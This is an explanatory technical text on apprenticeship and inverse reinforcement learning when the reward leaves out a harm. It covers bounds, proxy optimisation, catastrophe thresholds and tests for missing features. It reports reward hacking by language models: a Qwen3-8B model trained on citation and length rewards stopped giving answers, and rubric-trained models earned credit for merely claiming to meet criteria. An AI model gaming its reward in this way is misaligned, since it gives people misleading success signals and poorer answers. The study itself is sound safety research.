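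Geiger and Straehle also tested imitators on about 1,500 drives of around 20 seconds each, which drones had filmed on a straight stretch of highway. GAIL, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, crashed or left the road in 13% of runs with one kind of policy and 11% with another. These rates were probably higher than they would be on a road, because the other cars in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. Geiger and Straehle's own method, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, had a crash rate of 0%, but its paths were further from the human drivers', with average errors of 0.57 to 0.60 against GAIL's 0.47 and 0.44. Its safety also depended on the designers having named collisions and the road's edge as things to avoid.

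More demonstrations help, but the number needed grows with the size of the harm. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a bound on the reward shortfall of an imitator that learns to predict the demonstrator's actions. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, the bound is proportional to R/n, where R is the range of possible total rewards and n is the number of demonstrations. If a possible accident widens that range from 10 to 10,000, keeping the same bound takes 1,000 times as many demonstrations.

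Sometimes no amount of data is enough, because the learner can't do what the demonstrator does. A self-driving car may be unable to read hand gestures at a junction, and worn joints may prevent a robot from repeating a movement. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for this case with rewards between 0 and 1. Apart from sampling error, the learner's shortfall is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the total absolute difference between the demonstrator's state-action distribution and the closest one the learner can achieve. If that difference is 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.6. For rewards with a range of 1,000, it is 600. The bound applies even when the learner can't copy the demonstrator, but it still assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class.

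*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a guarantee about rare events for one kind of imitator. The learner keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to act instead. The paper proves that an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, while requests for help become rarer. In a toy example, a travel agency's clients leave if they get the wrong kind of recommendation. The learner asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. The method needs a demonstrator who remains available and a model class that contains the demonstrator's true policy.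 It also limits the probability of a bad event, not the probability times the harm, so the expected harm could still be large if the event is harmful enough.

### Representation error

Syed and Schapire's theorem does make some allowance for a true reward outside the class, through the representation error. Syed and Schapire define it as

ε_R = min over w of max over s of |R(s) − w·φ(s)|,

the largest gap at any state between the true reward and the best approximation in the class. It costs the guarantee 2ε_R/(1 − γ). At each step, replacing the true reward with its approximation changes a policy's reward by at most ε_R, and over a whole discounted run by at most ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R/(1 − γ). The approximation may flatter the apprentice by that much and undervalue the demonstrator by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2.

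With a representation error of ε_R = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the term is 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1.0. When the cart makes its choice repeatedly with the same γ, the guaranteed gain is 1.6, so subtracting the term would leave 0.6. An error of 0.08 would reduce the guaranteed gain to zero.

Abbeel and Ng have a similar result for feature matching. They describe the loss as "graceful degradation" because it grows only in proportion to the largest gap between the true reward and the best approximation the features allow. That is a fair description if the gap is small, but an omitted harm may be far larger than every listed reward, in which case both the gap and the loss are large.

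Even moderate errors in the features can matter. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum in a 10-by-10 grid and measured the squared difference between the apprentice's and the demonstrator's action probabilities. This difference rose from 0.047 to 0.247 on average for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, although results varied widely between runs. It rose only from 0.005 to 0.016 for Neu and Szepesvári's best method, which adjusts the reward until the resulting actions match the demonstrator's. The measure favours a method that fits actions directly, and it doesn't show how much reward either apprentice lost. But the results suggest that a learner tied to the demonstrator's actions depends less on having the right features.

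To calculate the cart's representation error ε_R, suppose that speed and load count equally in the true reward and that each run is a single decision, so γ = 0 and the term is 2ε_R. When the hazard H on B is small, the best approximation shifts some weight from speed to load. This lowers B's approximate reward and raises C's, splitting the error equally between them, so ε_R = H/2. Once H reaches 0.6, all the weight is on load and the approximation can't lower B any further, so above that point the error is H − 0.3.

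| Harm H on route B | True change | ε_R | Guaranteed change, 0.16 − 2ε_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.24 |
| 1 | −0.24 | 0.7 | −1.24 |
| 10 | −3.84 | 9.7 | −19.24 |

The guarantee is correct in every row but cautious. It stops ensuring an improvement at H = 0.16, although the apprentice does better than the demonstrator until H reaches 0.4. At H = 10 it ensures only that the apprentice will lose no more than 19.24, which gives a designer no reason to use the apprentice. If H has no upper limit, the possible loss has none either. The designer also can't calculate ε_R from the recordings, because the formula contains the true reward.

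### Teaching risk

The representation error looks at the single worst state. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, instead measure how much of the true reward lies in directions that the learner can't see. The true reward is w*·φ(s), where the weight vector w* has length 1 and may contain negative entries. The learner observes only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest. A direction v is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. The *teaching risk* is

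ρ = max of w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

It is 0 if nothing invisible affects the reward and 1 if the reward depends only on invisible directions.

The bound for feature matching follows almost directly. Let d = μ(π) − μ_E be the difference between the two policies' true feature expectations. If the apprentice matches every feature it can see, then Ad = 0. Dividing d by its length ‖d‖ gives an invisible direction of length 1, so w*·d/‖d‖ is at most ρ. The same is true of −d, and therefore

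|V(π) − V(π_E)| ≤ ρ‖d‖.

Haug and colleagues illustrate this with five cells in a row, whose rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at each step. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and then alternate between cells 4 and 5. The learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell. That cell has no reward, so the learner sees none of the features that determine reward, and ρ = 1.

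The mirror-image policy goes to the left end and alternates between cells 1 and 2. It visits the middle cell exactly as often as the best policy does, so feature matching can't distinguish the two. The figures below use γ = 0.9 and scale the rewards so that w* has length 1.

| Policy | Discounted visits to cell 3 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between cells 4 and 5 (demonstrator) | 0.54 | 3.92 |
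| Alternates between cells 1 and 2 | 0.54 | −3.92 |
| Alternates between cells 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 1.32 |
| Alternates between cells 2 and 3 | 4.65 | −1.32 |

The first two policies differ by 7.85 in true value, so the bound ρ‖d‖ of 8.30 is nearly tight here. Haug and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the demonstrator would do better to demonstrate the third policy. A feature matcher might still pick the fourth policy, the third's mirror image, but it would then score −1.32 instead of −3.92.

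Now suppose the learner tries to beat the demonstrator instead of matching it, with "in the middle cell" as its only listed feature. The true reward gives this feature zero weight, which is consistent with the assumption that the weight is nonnegative. The learner can visit the middle cell 4.65 times instead of 0.54, so it computes a guaranteed gain of 4.11, but the extra visits add nothing to the true reward. The third and fourth policies tie, so the learner will choose either one or a mixture of them, and its true value will fall by between 2.60 and 5.25.

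Haug and colleagues' main theorem covers a learner that doesn't match exactly. If the visible difference ‖Ad‖ is less than ε, then the gap in true value is less than

ε/σ + ρD,

where σ is the least that A shrinks or stretches any direction at right angles to the invisible ones, and D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The first term covers the visible part of d and the second covers the invisible part. For a learner that is trying to match, ε is small. For one that is trying to do better, the visible difference is the whole purpose. In the five-cell example σ = 1, the visible difference is 4.11 and D is at least 8.30, so the bound is more than 12.4. The best and worst policies are only 7.85 apart, so the theorem tells the designer nothing.

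The known signs allow a more useful version. If A only drops features, the listed part of the true change is at least v* times the total weight on the listed features, and the omitted part is at most ρ times the length of the invisible part of d. The apprentice is sure to improve only if the first bound is larger than the second.

In experiments with 100 features and randomly chosen matrices, Haug and colleagues found that the performance of feature-matching learners varied less as the teaching risk fell. The learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic for typical cases. But they had no incentive to move in invisible directions, while a maximin learner has that incentive wherever such a move raises the listed features.

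Calculating ρ requires the true weights, which Haug and colleagues assume the teacher knows. Even with those weights, ρ measures the proportion of the reward that is invisible, not the size of the harm. For the cart with a hazard on B and equal weights on speed and load, ρ = H/√(0.5 + H²), which is about 0.49 at H = 0.4 and 0.998 at H = 10. Raising H from 10 to 1,000 increases the cart's loss from 3.84 to 399.84, but ρ barely changes because it is always below 1.

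## Deciding whether an omitted harm can grow without limit

An omitted harm can be "without limit" in two senses. The harm H on the cart's route B is a fixed but unknown number. It may be very large, but running the solver longer doesn't increase the loss. Another kind of harm keeps growing as the apprentice gets better at raising the listed features, so a designer may see gains at first and heavy losses later.

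In a fixed finite problem with discounting, an omitted harm cannot grow without limit. Suppose every omitted harm lies between 0 and h_max per step. A policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the apprentice can cause at most h_max/(1 − γ) more harm than the demonstrator. With γ = 0.9 and h_max = 10, that is 100. Harm can keep growing only if the problem is open-ended. A harm that doubles at every step has an infinite discounted total when γ = 0.9, because each step adds 1.8 times as much as the one before, but modeling it requires infinitely many states, one for each level of harm.

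Even in a finite problem, an agent can end up with the worst average reward possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent waits in the first state until it can move on to the second. The second state gives a reward of −1 per step, and from there the agent can stay or go to the third, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the start. Suppose the chance of leaving the first state is 1% per step and the large reward is 100. Repeating the loop then earns about 0.97 per step. If the designer's reward function mistakenly gives the second state +5 instead of −1, staying there looks best, at 5 per step against about 1.03 for the loop. An agent that stays there gets a true reward of −1 per step forever, which is the lowest average possible in this problem.

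Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that such failures are often possible. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. When the learner can choose any stationary policy in a finite problem, every pair is hackable unless both functions rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice.

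### Attributes that share a resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the best-known argument that leaving something a person values out of the reward can reduce that person's utility without limit. They describe the world by L attributes, s₁, …, s_L. The person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Attribute i can't fall below a floor bᵢ. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. C represents a shared resource such as money, time or attention. Once the resource runs out, more of one attribute means less of another.

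The person gives a machine a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of them. The machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. In apprenticeship learning terms, the J attributes are the listed features, and a fall in any other attribute is an omitted harm.

Their first theorem states that if this process settles at a state s\*, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction. If some omitted attribute k were above its floor at s\*, lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on k, but C would fall below zero. Since C is continuous, there would then be room to raise some listed attribute j a little. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so s\* would not be the maximum.

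Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement. The table shows one possible path that starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, with every floor set at zero.

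| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises to 20, its maximum, then falls below its starting value. It drops by 1.86 while the proxy gains its last 0.14. A designer who watched only the proxy would see improvement throughout.

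The loss in this example is finite, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of their second theorem, which concerns unlimited losses. Utility here is a sum of squares, which rises with an attribute only while that attribute is positive. With the floors at zero, utility can't fall below zero, however hard the machine optimises.

### When the loss has no bottom

The second theorem gives a condition for unlimited losses. The condition is that, for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u is *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then makes the world either infeasible or worse than u. This condition holds exactly when, for every target u, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute makes the machine push utility down to u or below.

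The proof that compactness leads to the loss starts from the set of states with utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy value. If the floor is low enough, lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees resources to raise a listed one. This raises the proxy above its highest value in the set, so a machine that maximizes the proxy must leave the set, and utility falls below u.

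The floors in this theorem depend on u, so the theorem doesn't imply that losses are unlimited in a world with fixed floors. If every attribute has a finite floor, utility never falls below U(b₁, …, b_L). Neth makes a related objection in *Against Proxy Optimization* with a two-attribute example. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, both floors are zero and the proxy is x alone. The machine ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, so utility falls by about 1.75 from a start at (3, 3) but rises by about 0.25 from a start at (2, 2).

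Lowering the floor on y in Neth's example gives the unlimited loss that the theorem describes.

| Floor on y | Final x | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −1,000 | 4.32 | −995.68 |

The proxy cannot exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, so the whole fall in utility comes with a rise of only 0.07 in x. A small remaining gain on the listed attributes therefore does not mean that the remaining harm is small.

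Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below, although such functions can show the same pattern. If utility is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better, maximising x still leads to the same poor corner. A lower bound on utility therefore rules out an infinite loss, but the apprentice can still lose most of the utility available.

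### Why hedging over the weights doesn't help

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine has one fixed proxy, whereas Syed and Schapire's apprentice maximises its smallest lead over the demonstrator across the listed features, which guards against every weighting of them. This objective doesn't quite fit the first theorem, because raising a single listed feature increases the objective only if that feature has the smallest lead.

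Raising all the listed attributes together repairs the proof. Suppose the apprentice has made its smallest lead as large as possible while some omitted attribute k is still above its floor. Lowering k slightly takes C below zero. By continuity, every listed attribute can then rise by the same δ > 0 without breaking the constraint. Every lead, including the smallest, grows by δ. This contradicts the assumption, so every omitted attribute must end at its floor. The same change extends the second theorem's argument for unlimited losses.

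In the recommendation example, suppose the demonstrator is at the starting state, scoring 2 each on revenue and engagement and 6 each on diversity and well-being. An apprentice whose reward class includes only revenue and engagement ends at 7.07 on each. It is guaranteed to gain 5.07 over the demonstrator for any weights on those two features that add up to 1, but utility falls from 16 to 14.14. The demonstrator's scores on diversity and well-being have no effect on the apprentice's result.

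Hedging does protect against a different mistake, which is including every attribute in the proxy but weighing them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's software includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but the software may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They prove that when the set of feasible states is bounded, some such proxy drives true value down to a given level if and only if a state on the *Pareto frontier*, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, has a true value at or below that level. The theorem shows that a bad proxy exists, but not how likely one is.

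An apprentice that maximises its smallest lead avoids this failure if every attribute is on its list. Its smallest lead is never negative, so no attribute ends below the demonstrator's level, and any utility that rises with every attribute is at least as high as the demonstrator's. The method therefore protects a designer who has listed every attribute that matters but doesn't know how much each one matters, and it gives no comparable guarantee if the designer has left one out.

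### Catastrophe when the true reward is bounded

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a similar warning with a different argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They assume the true reward always lies between −1 and 1, so no loss can exceed 2. They ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it from losing nearly everything of value.

Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, which makes the objective what they call consequentialist. The result doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, as in training a system to imitate people. Syed and Schapire's rewards are consequentialist in this sense because they depend on the states a policy visits.

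The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained robot that falls over and lies still is an example. It is useless but does little damage.
- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows its environment but optimises an objective containing no information about the true reward. A superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to suit a random neural network is an example.

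Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is far above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline.

Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to keep the agent at or above the threshold:

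information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins whose chances of heads are the two numbers in brackets. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because a designer who identifies one safe outcome may find that it can't be reached, and so needs a long list of alternatives.

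Suppose V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy must contain about 4 billion bits. A yes-or-no judgement from a person supplies at most one bit, so supplying them all would take about 4 billion judgements.

Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for software that runs a power grid. One outcome might take terabytes to specify, and there might be millions or billions of outcomes to specify. For D to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to make up about one in 2^(8 trillion) of all outcomes. That is conceivable if an outcome is a long raw recording, since almost all possible recordings are noise. But a short rule could then exclude the noise, and the theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other.

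A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into known clusters with the same reward, but rewards in different clusters must still be independent. Apprenticeship learning instead assumes that a few weights determine the reward of every state. If that assumption were exactly right, learning the weights would be enough. The theorem is relevant to any part of the true reward that the features miss, and its bound is a concern only to the extent that this part is irregular.

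### Why a less capable agent can do better

Under the same conditions, weak optimisation can be safe and useful. Marklund and colleagues start from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies and penalise the agent for moving away from it. A number λ sets how hard the agent optimises the proxy. They prove that however strictly the proxy's information is limited, some proxy and some λ give a result better than V₀. The only further condition is that some starting policies have a chance of being truly better than others.

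To see why, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely starting policies. Of these, 500 have no effect and a proxy score of 0. Another 499 are mildly helpful, with a true reward of 0.1 and a proxy score of 1. The last one does severe damage, with a true reward of −1, but has a proxy score of 2. The penalised objective multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × proxy score), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1.

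| λ | Average proxy score | Chance of the harmful policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.3% | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 3.7% | 0.055 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 23% | −0.151 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 98% | −0.976 |

Most of the extra probability goes to the helpful policies when λ is low, because there are so many of them. As λ rises and optimisation gets stronger, almost all of it goes to the highest-scoring policy, which is the only one of the 1,000 that the proxy scores incorrectly.

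*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports the same pattern for language models whose reward is wrong about the best responses. Performance can look acceptable while the model stays close to its starting point, then collapse as it moves further away. A reward that ranked about the best 10% of responses correctly worked nearly as well as a perfect one, even if it misranked the rest.

### A language model that stopped answering

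Experiments with language models show how such a loss happens in practice. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer legal questions with a reward that gave positive weight to the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of each answer. No part of the reward measured whether the answer was right. During reinforcement learning, the model produced several answers to each question and became more likely to give those that scored above the group's average.

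The smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training. The table compares the model before and after on 320 yes-or-no questions it had not trained on.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses that give an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |

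The trained model beats its starting point on every listed feature, so its guaranteed gain over that starting point is positive for any nonnegative weights. Hedging over the weights would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The cause resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's shared resource. Responses could have at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the required answer came last. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which left no room for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell how much of the fall comes from this crowding out and how much from a learned preference for not answering.

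The size of the loss depends on which true score is used. Sahoo and Shenk also use a score that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Calculated from the percentages above, that score falls only from about 0.10 to 0.035, because the original model was often wrong. The trained model was right on 65.7% of the questions it answered, compared with 55.6% for the original model, but it answered only about 35 questions.

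Qwen3-8B is also not a pure imitator, since its developers had already trained it beyond copying human text. *OPD Before RL* (2026) starts closer to imitation. It trains a model on a teacher's responses, then uses reinforcement learning against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. The model's score reached 0.830, but fell to 0.404 when the grader was told not to give credit for only claiming to meet the criteria. The grader was the same model both times, so the extra credit came from a loophole in the original grading.

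More accurate grading doesn't add criteria missing from the list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a stronger grader reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a rubric experiment with a strong grader. In that experiment, judges working without the rubric still preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts.

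### Testing the assumptions in a particular problem

A designer can't tell from these theorems whether a particular harm will grow. The first question is whether the listed features compete with the omitted one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes that every sacrifice of an omitted attribute makes room for a gain on the listed ones. The cart doesn't meet this condition, because using route B more often lowers its load. The apprentice therefore stops at 50% on the hazardous route instead of going to 100%.

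Some attributes don't compete. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. If its reward covers only two of them, the third may stay dirty, but cleaning the other two doesn't make it dirtier. Listed and omitted attributes can even improve together, as when smoother driving saves both fuel and tyres. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true performance under an imperfect proxy may improve throughout, or fall at first and recover later, instead of rising and then falling.

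The next check is whether physical limits cap the harm. A warehouse cart can damage only so many goods, and wear on a floor ends when the floor is unusable. Such limits make the loss finite, so the designer can include it in the calculation for a fixed harm. They are reassuring only if the worst possible state is tolerable. For a cart that works among people, the limit may be the death of everyone nearby, and a guaranteed gain in speed and load can't outweigh that.

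Early stopping can keep the apprentice in the region where true value is still rising, but the designer needs a way to tell when to stop. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had a second, stronger model grade its responses every 20 steps. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Removing a random half of the criteria at each step, which hedges among them, reduced that fall to 16.4 points. The stronger grader revealed the decline because its errors differed from the training grader's, so it would not reveal a harm that both graders missed.

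Unlike LPAL, the apprenticeship learning algorithm MWAL produces intermediate apprentices, so it can be stopped early. But after one round with the cart, its mixture takes route B every time. Stopping early therefore gives a less balanced apprentice, which may be further from the demonstrator than the finished one.

Finally, the designer may be able to revise the objective as the work goes on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses. They prove that a proxy made from the most sensitive attributes improves true utility if the changes are small enough and the machine never reduces an omitted attribute without using the freed resources. Without the second condition, the machine might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it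 off at once.

In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start, sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.083 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right attributes to pursue. Once all four attributes reach level 5, their sensitivities are equal. A designer who checked regularly would stop there, at the maximum utility of 20.

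Revising the reward has worked less well with language models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that updating a learned reward realigned it with an expert model's judgement. But when the reward learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the model over-optimised it again within 200 training steps of each update. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which repeated retraining on human feedback slowed over-optimisation but brought smaller gains each time. Revision also depends on someone noticing the damage between updates, and a designer can't measure the sensitivity of an attribute that nobody has thought of.

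## Checking whether the reward class leaves something out

If a demonstrator acts on a concern that the designer never listed, the v* computed from the recordings can be positive, which means that no reward in the class makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. Either the demonstrator is unskilled or hampered, and the apprentice's gain is real, or the demonstrator is giving up some of the listed features to protect something unlisted, which the apprentice will stop protecting.

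A demonstrator who makes no mistakes can still leave v* positive if the controls are limited, as with the joystick used to steer a robot arm in the study by Li and colleagues.

### Why a perfect demonstrator can look wasteful

v* can also be positive when the demonstrator has full control and no failings. Haug and colleagues consider a learner with a teaching risk above zero, meaning that part of the true reward lies in directions the learner can't observe. They prove that a policy that is optimal under the true reward is then suboptimal under every nonzero reward the learner can build from the features it observes. Syed and Schapire's reward class contains only such rewards, so v* is positive.

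The proof needs the technical assumption that the set of feature expectations policies can achieve is a solid body with a smooth surface. The optimal policy's feature expectations lie on that surface. A small step from there can lower the true reward while leaving every visible feature unchanged. Because the surface is smooth, this step leads inside the body, where all the visible features can be raised at once.

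In the recommendation system with four attributes, for example, a perfect demonstrator holds revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being at 5 each. If the learner's reward class includes only revenue and engagement, both could be 7.07, so the learner computes v* = 2.07 and the demonstrator looks wasteful. Taking that gain would cut true utility from 20 to 14.14.

In a finite problem the body has corners, and the result can fail. Suppose the cart's true reward puts 5/6 of its weight on speed and 1/6 on load, and route B has a hidden harm of only 0.05 per run. Route B is then worth 0.75 and the other two routes are worth 0.4 each, so an optimal demonstrator always takes B. A demonstrator who cared only about speed would also always take B, so v* is zero even though a relevant feature is missing. The check can detect a hidden harm only if the harm is large enough to change what the demonstrator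 does.

A second theorem from Haug and colleagues limits how wasteful an optimal demonstrator can look, and its proof doesn't need the smooth surface. For some weights of length 1 on the visible features, the demonstrator's shortfall is at most

D‖A‖ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the teaching risk, D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and ‖A‖ is the most that the learner's view stretches any vector, which is 1 if it only drops features. If an optimal demonstrator falls far short under all visible weights, the teaching risk must therefore be large.

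The cart's demonstrator falls short by at least 0.226 under any nonnegative weights of length 1. With the hazard measured as −1 on route B, D is 1.31, so if the demonstrator is optimal, ρ is at least 0.17. Under the weights that make all three routes equal, ρ is 0.43. But D depends on the scale of a feature that nobody has listed, so in practice we can use this reasoning as a warning that the reward class may omit something, but not to measure ρ.

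### A procedure in four steps

A designer who finds a positive v* can follow it up like this:

1. Calculate how large a hidden penalty would make the demonstrator's usual choice optimal.
2. List the states that the apprentice visits far more often than the demonstrator, and measure unlisted quantities there.
3. Ask the demonstrator, or people who know the domain, about those states.
4. Add what turns up to the features and recompute v*.

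### The smallest hidden penalty

The cart's demonstrator usually takes route A, which is worth 0.4 under any weights in the class. If the weight on speed is u, route B is worth 0.3 + 0.6u and route C is worth 0.9 − 0.6u. Route A is optimal once hidden penalties bring routes B and C down to 0.4.

| Weight on speed | Penalty needed on B | Penalty needed on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
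| 1/6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5/6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a speed weight of 5/6, a penalty of 0.4 on B is enough, because C is already worth only 0.4. No smaller total works at any weight. But the same total could instead fall on C or be split between the two routes, and we can't tell which from the recordings. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes more generally that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. The usual response is to look for the smallest set that fits, which is convenient but doesn't prove that this set is the true one.

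The designer can now ask whether a harm this large is plausible. A penalty of 0.4 equals the value of a whole run on route A, which seems high for noise or wear. It is more plausible as an average, since a rare but serious accident could produce it. The actual harm could also be larger than 0.4, because a capable demonstrator would avoid a more dangerous route too.

For larger problems, the calculation becomes a linear program. Its unknowns are the weights w, a hidden penalty h(s,a) for each state and action, and a value V(s) for each state:

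minimise the sum of all h(s,a), subject to

- V(s) ≥ w·φ(s,a) − h(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) for every state and action
- equality in that line, with h(s,a) = 0, for the demonstrator's usual action in each state the demonstrator visits
- nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and no negative penalties.

The solution gives both the total and the places where the penalties fall, although several solutions may tie, as they do for the cart.

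### Noise, habit or a hidden reason

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, test whether any reward in the class explains what a person did. Other methods, such as inverse reward design, assign a probability to each possible reward but assume that one of them is right. Bobu and colleagues assume that a person chooses a path with probability proportional to e^(β × value), so the choice is random at β = 0 and nearly perfect at high β. They estimate β along with the feature weights, and if β is low for all weights, the robot concludes that its features can't explain the person's behaviour.

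For the cart, the best-fitting β is zero because, under any weights in the class, the demonstrator's mixture is worth 0.44, less than the 0.533 average from choosing among the three routes at random. A random driver would take route A in about a third of runs, and the chance of taking it at least 16 times in 20 is about one in 40,000. The demonstrator's preference for A is therefore systematic, which rules out plain noise but leaves habit, ignorance of the other routes' merits and a hidden reason as possible explanations. Restricted controls are an unlikely explanation, because the demonstrator sometimes takes B and C.

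Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, a distance no feature measured, confidence was low for all weights, as it should have been.

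Two further tests showed the method's limits. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently took the laptop to be the reason. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's measure gave a better score to lowering it at once, so a single gradual demonstration looked poor even though the right feature was on the list. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence can mean either a missing feature or a wrong model of how people behave, and a positive v* is ambiguous in much the same way.

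### Where the apprentice goes more often

An omitted harm matters only where the apprentice's visits differ from the demonstrator's, so the designer should look first where visits rise most. LPAL returns the apprentice's occupancy measure, and the designer can estimate the demonstrator's from the recordings. For the cart, visits rise on routes B and C. The designer should also check state-action pairs that the demonstrator never used, even if the apprentice rarely uses them, because the recordings don't show what happens there.

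On routes B and C, the designer could measure near misses, noise, vibration and how close the cart comes to people. The designer should start with the demonstrator's runs on these routes, since examining them adds no risk. Near misses are more informative than rare accidents, which a short trial usually wouldn't include.

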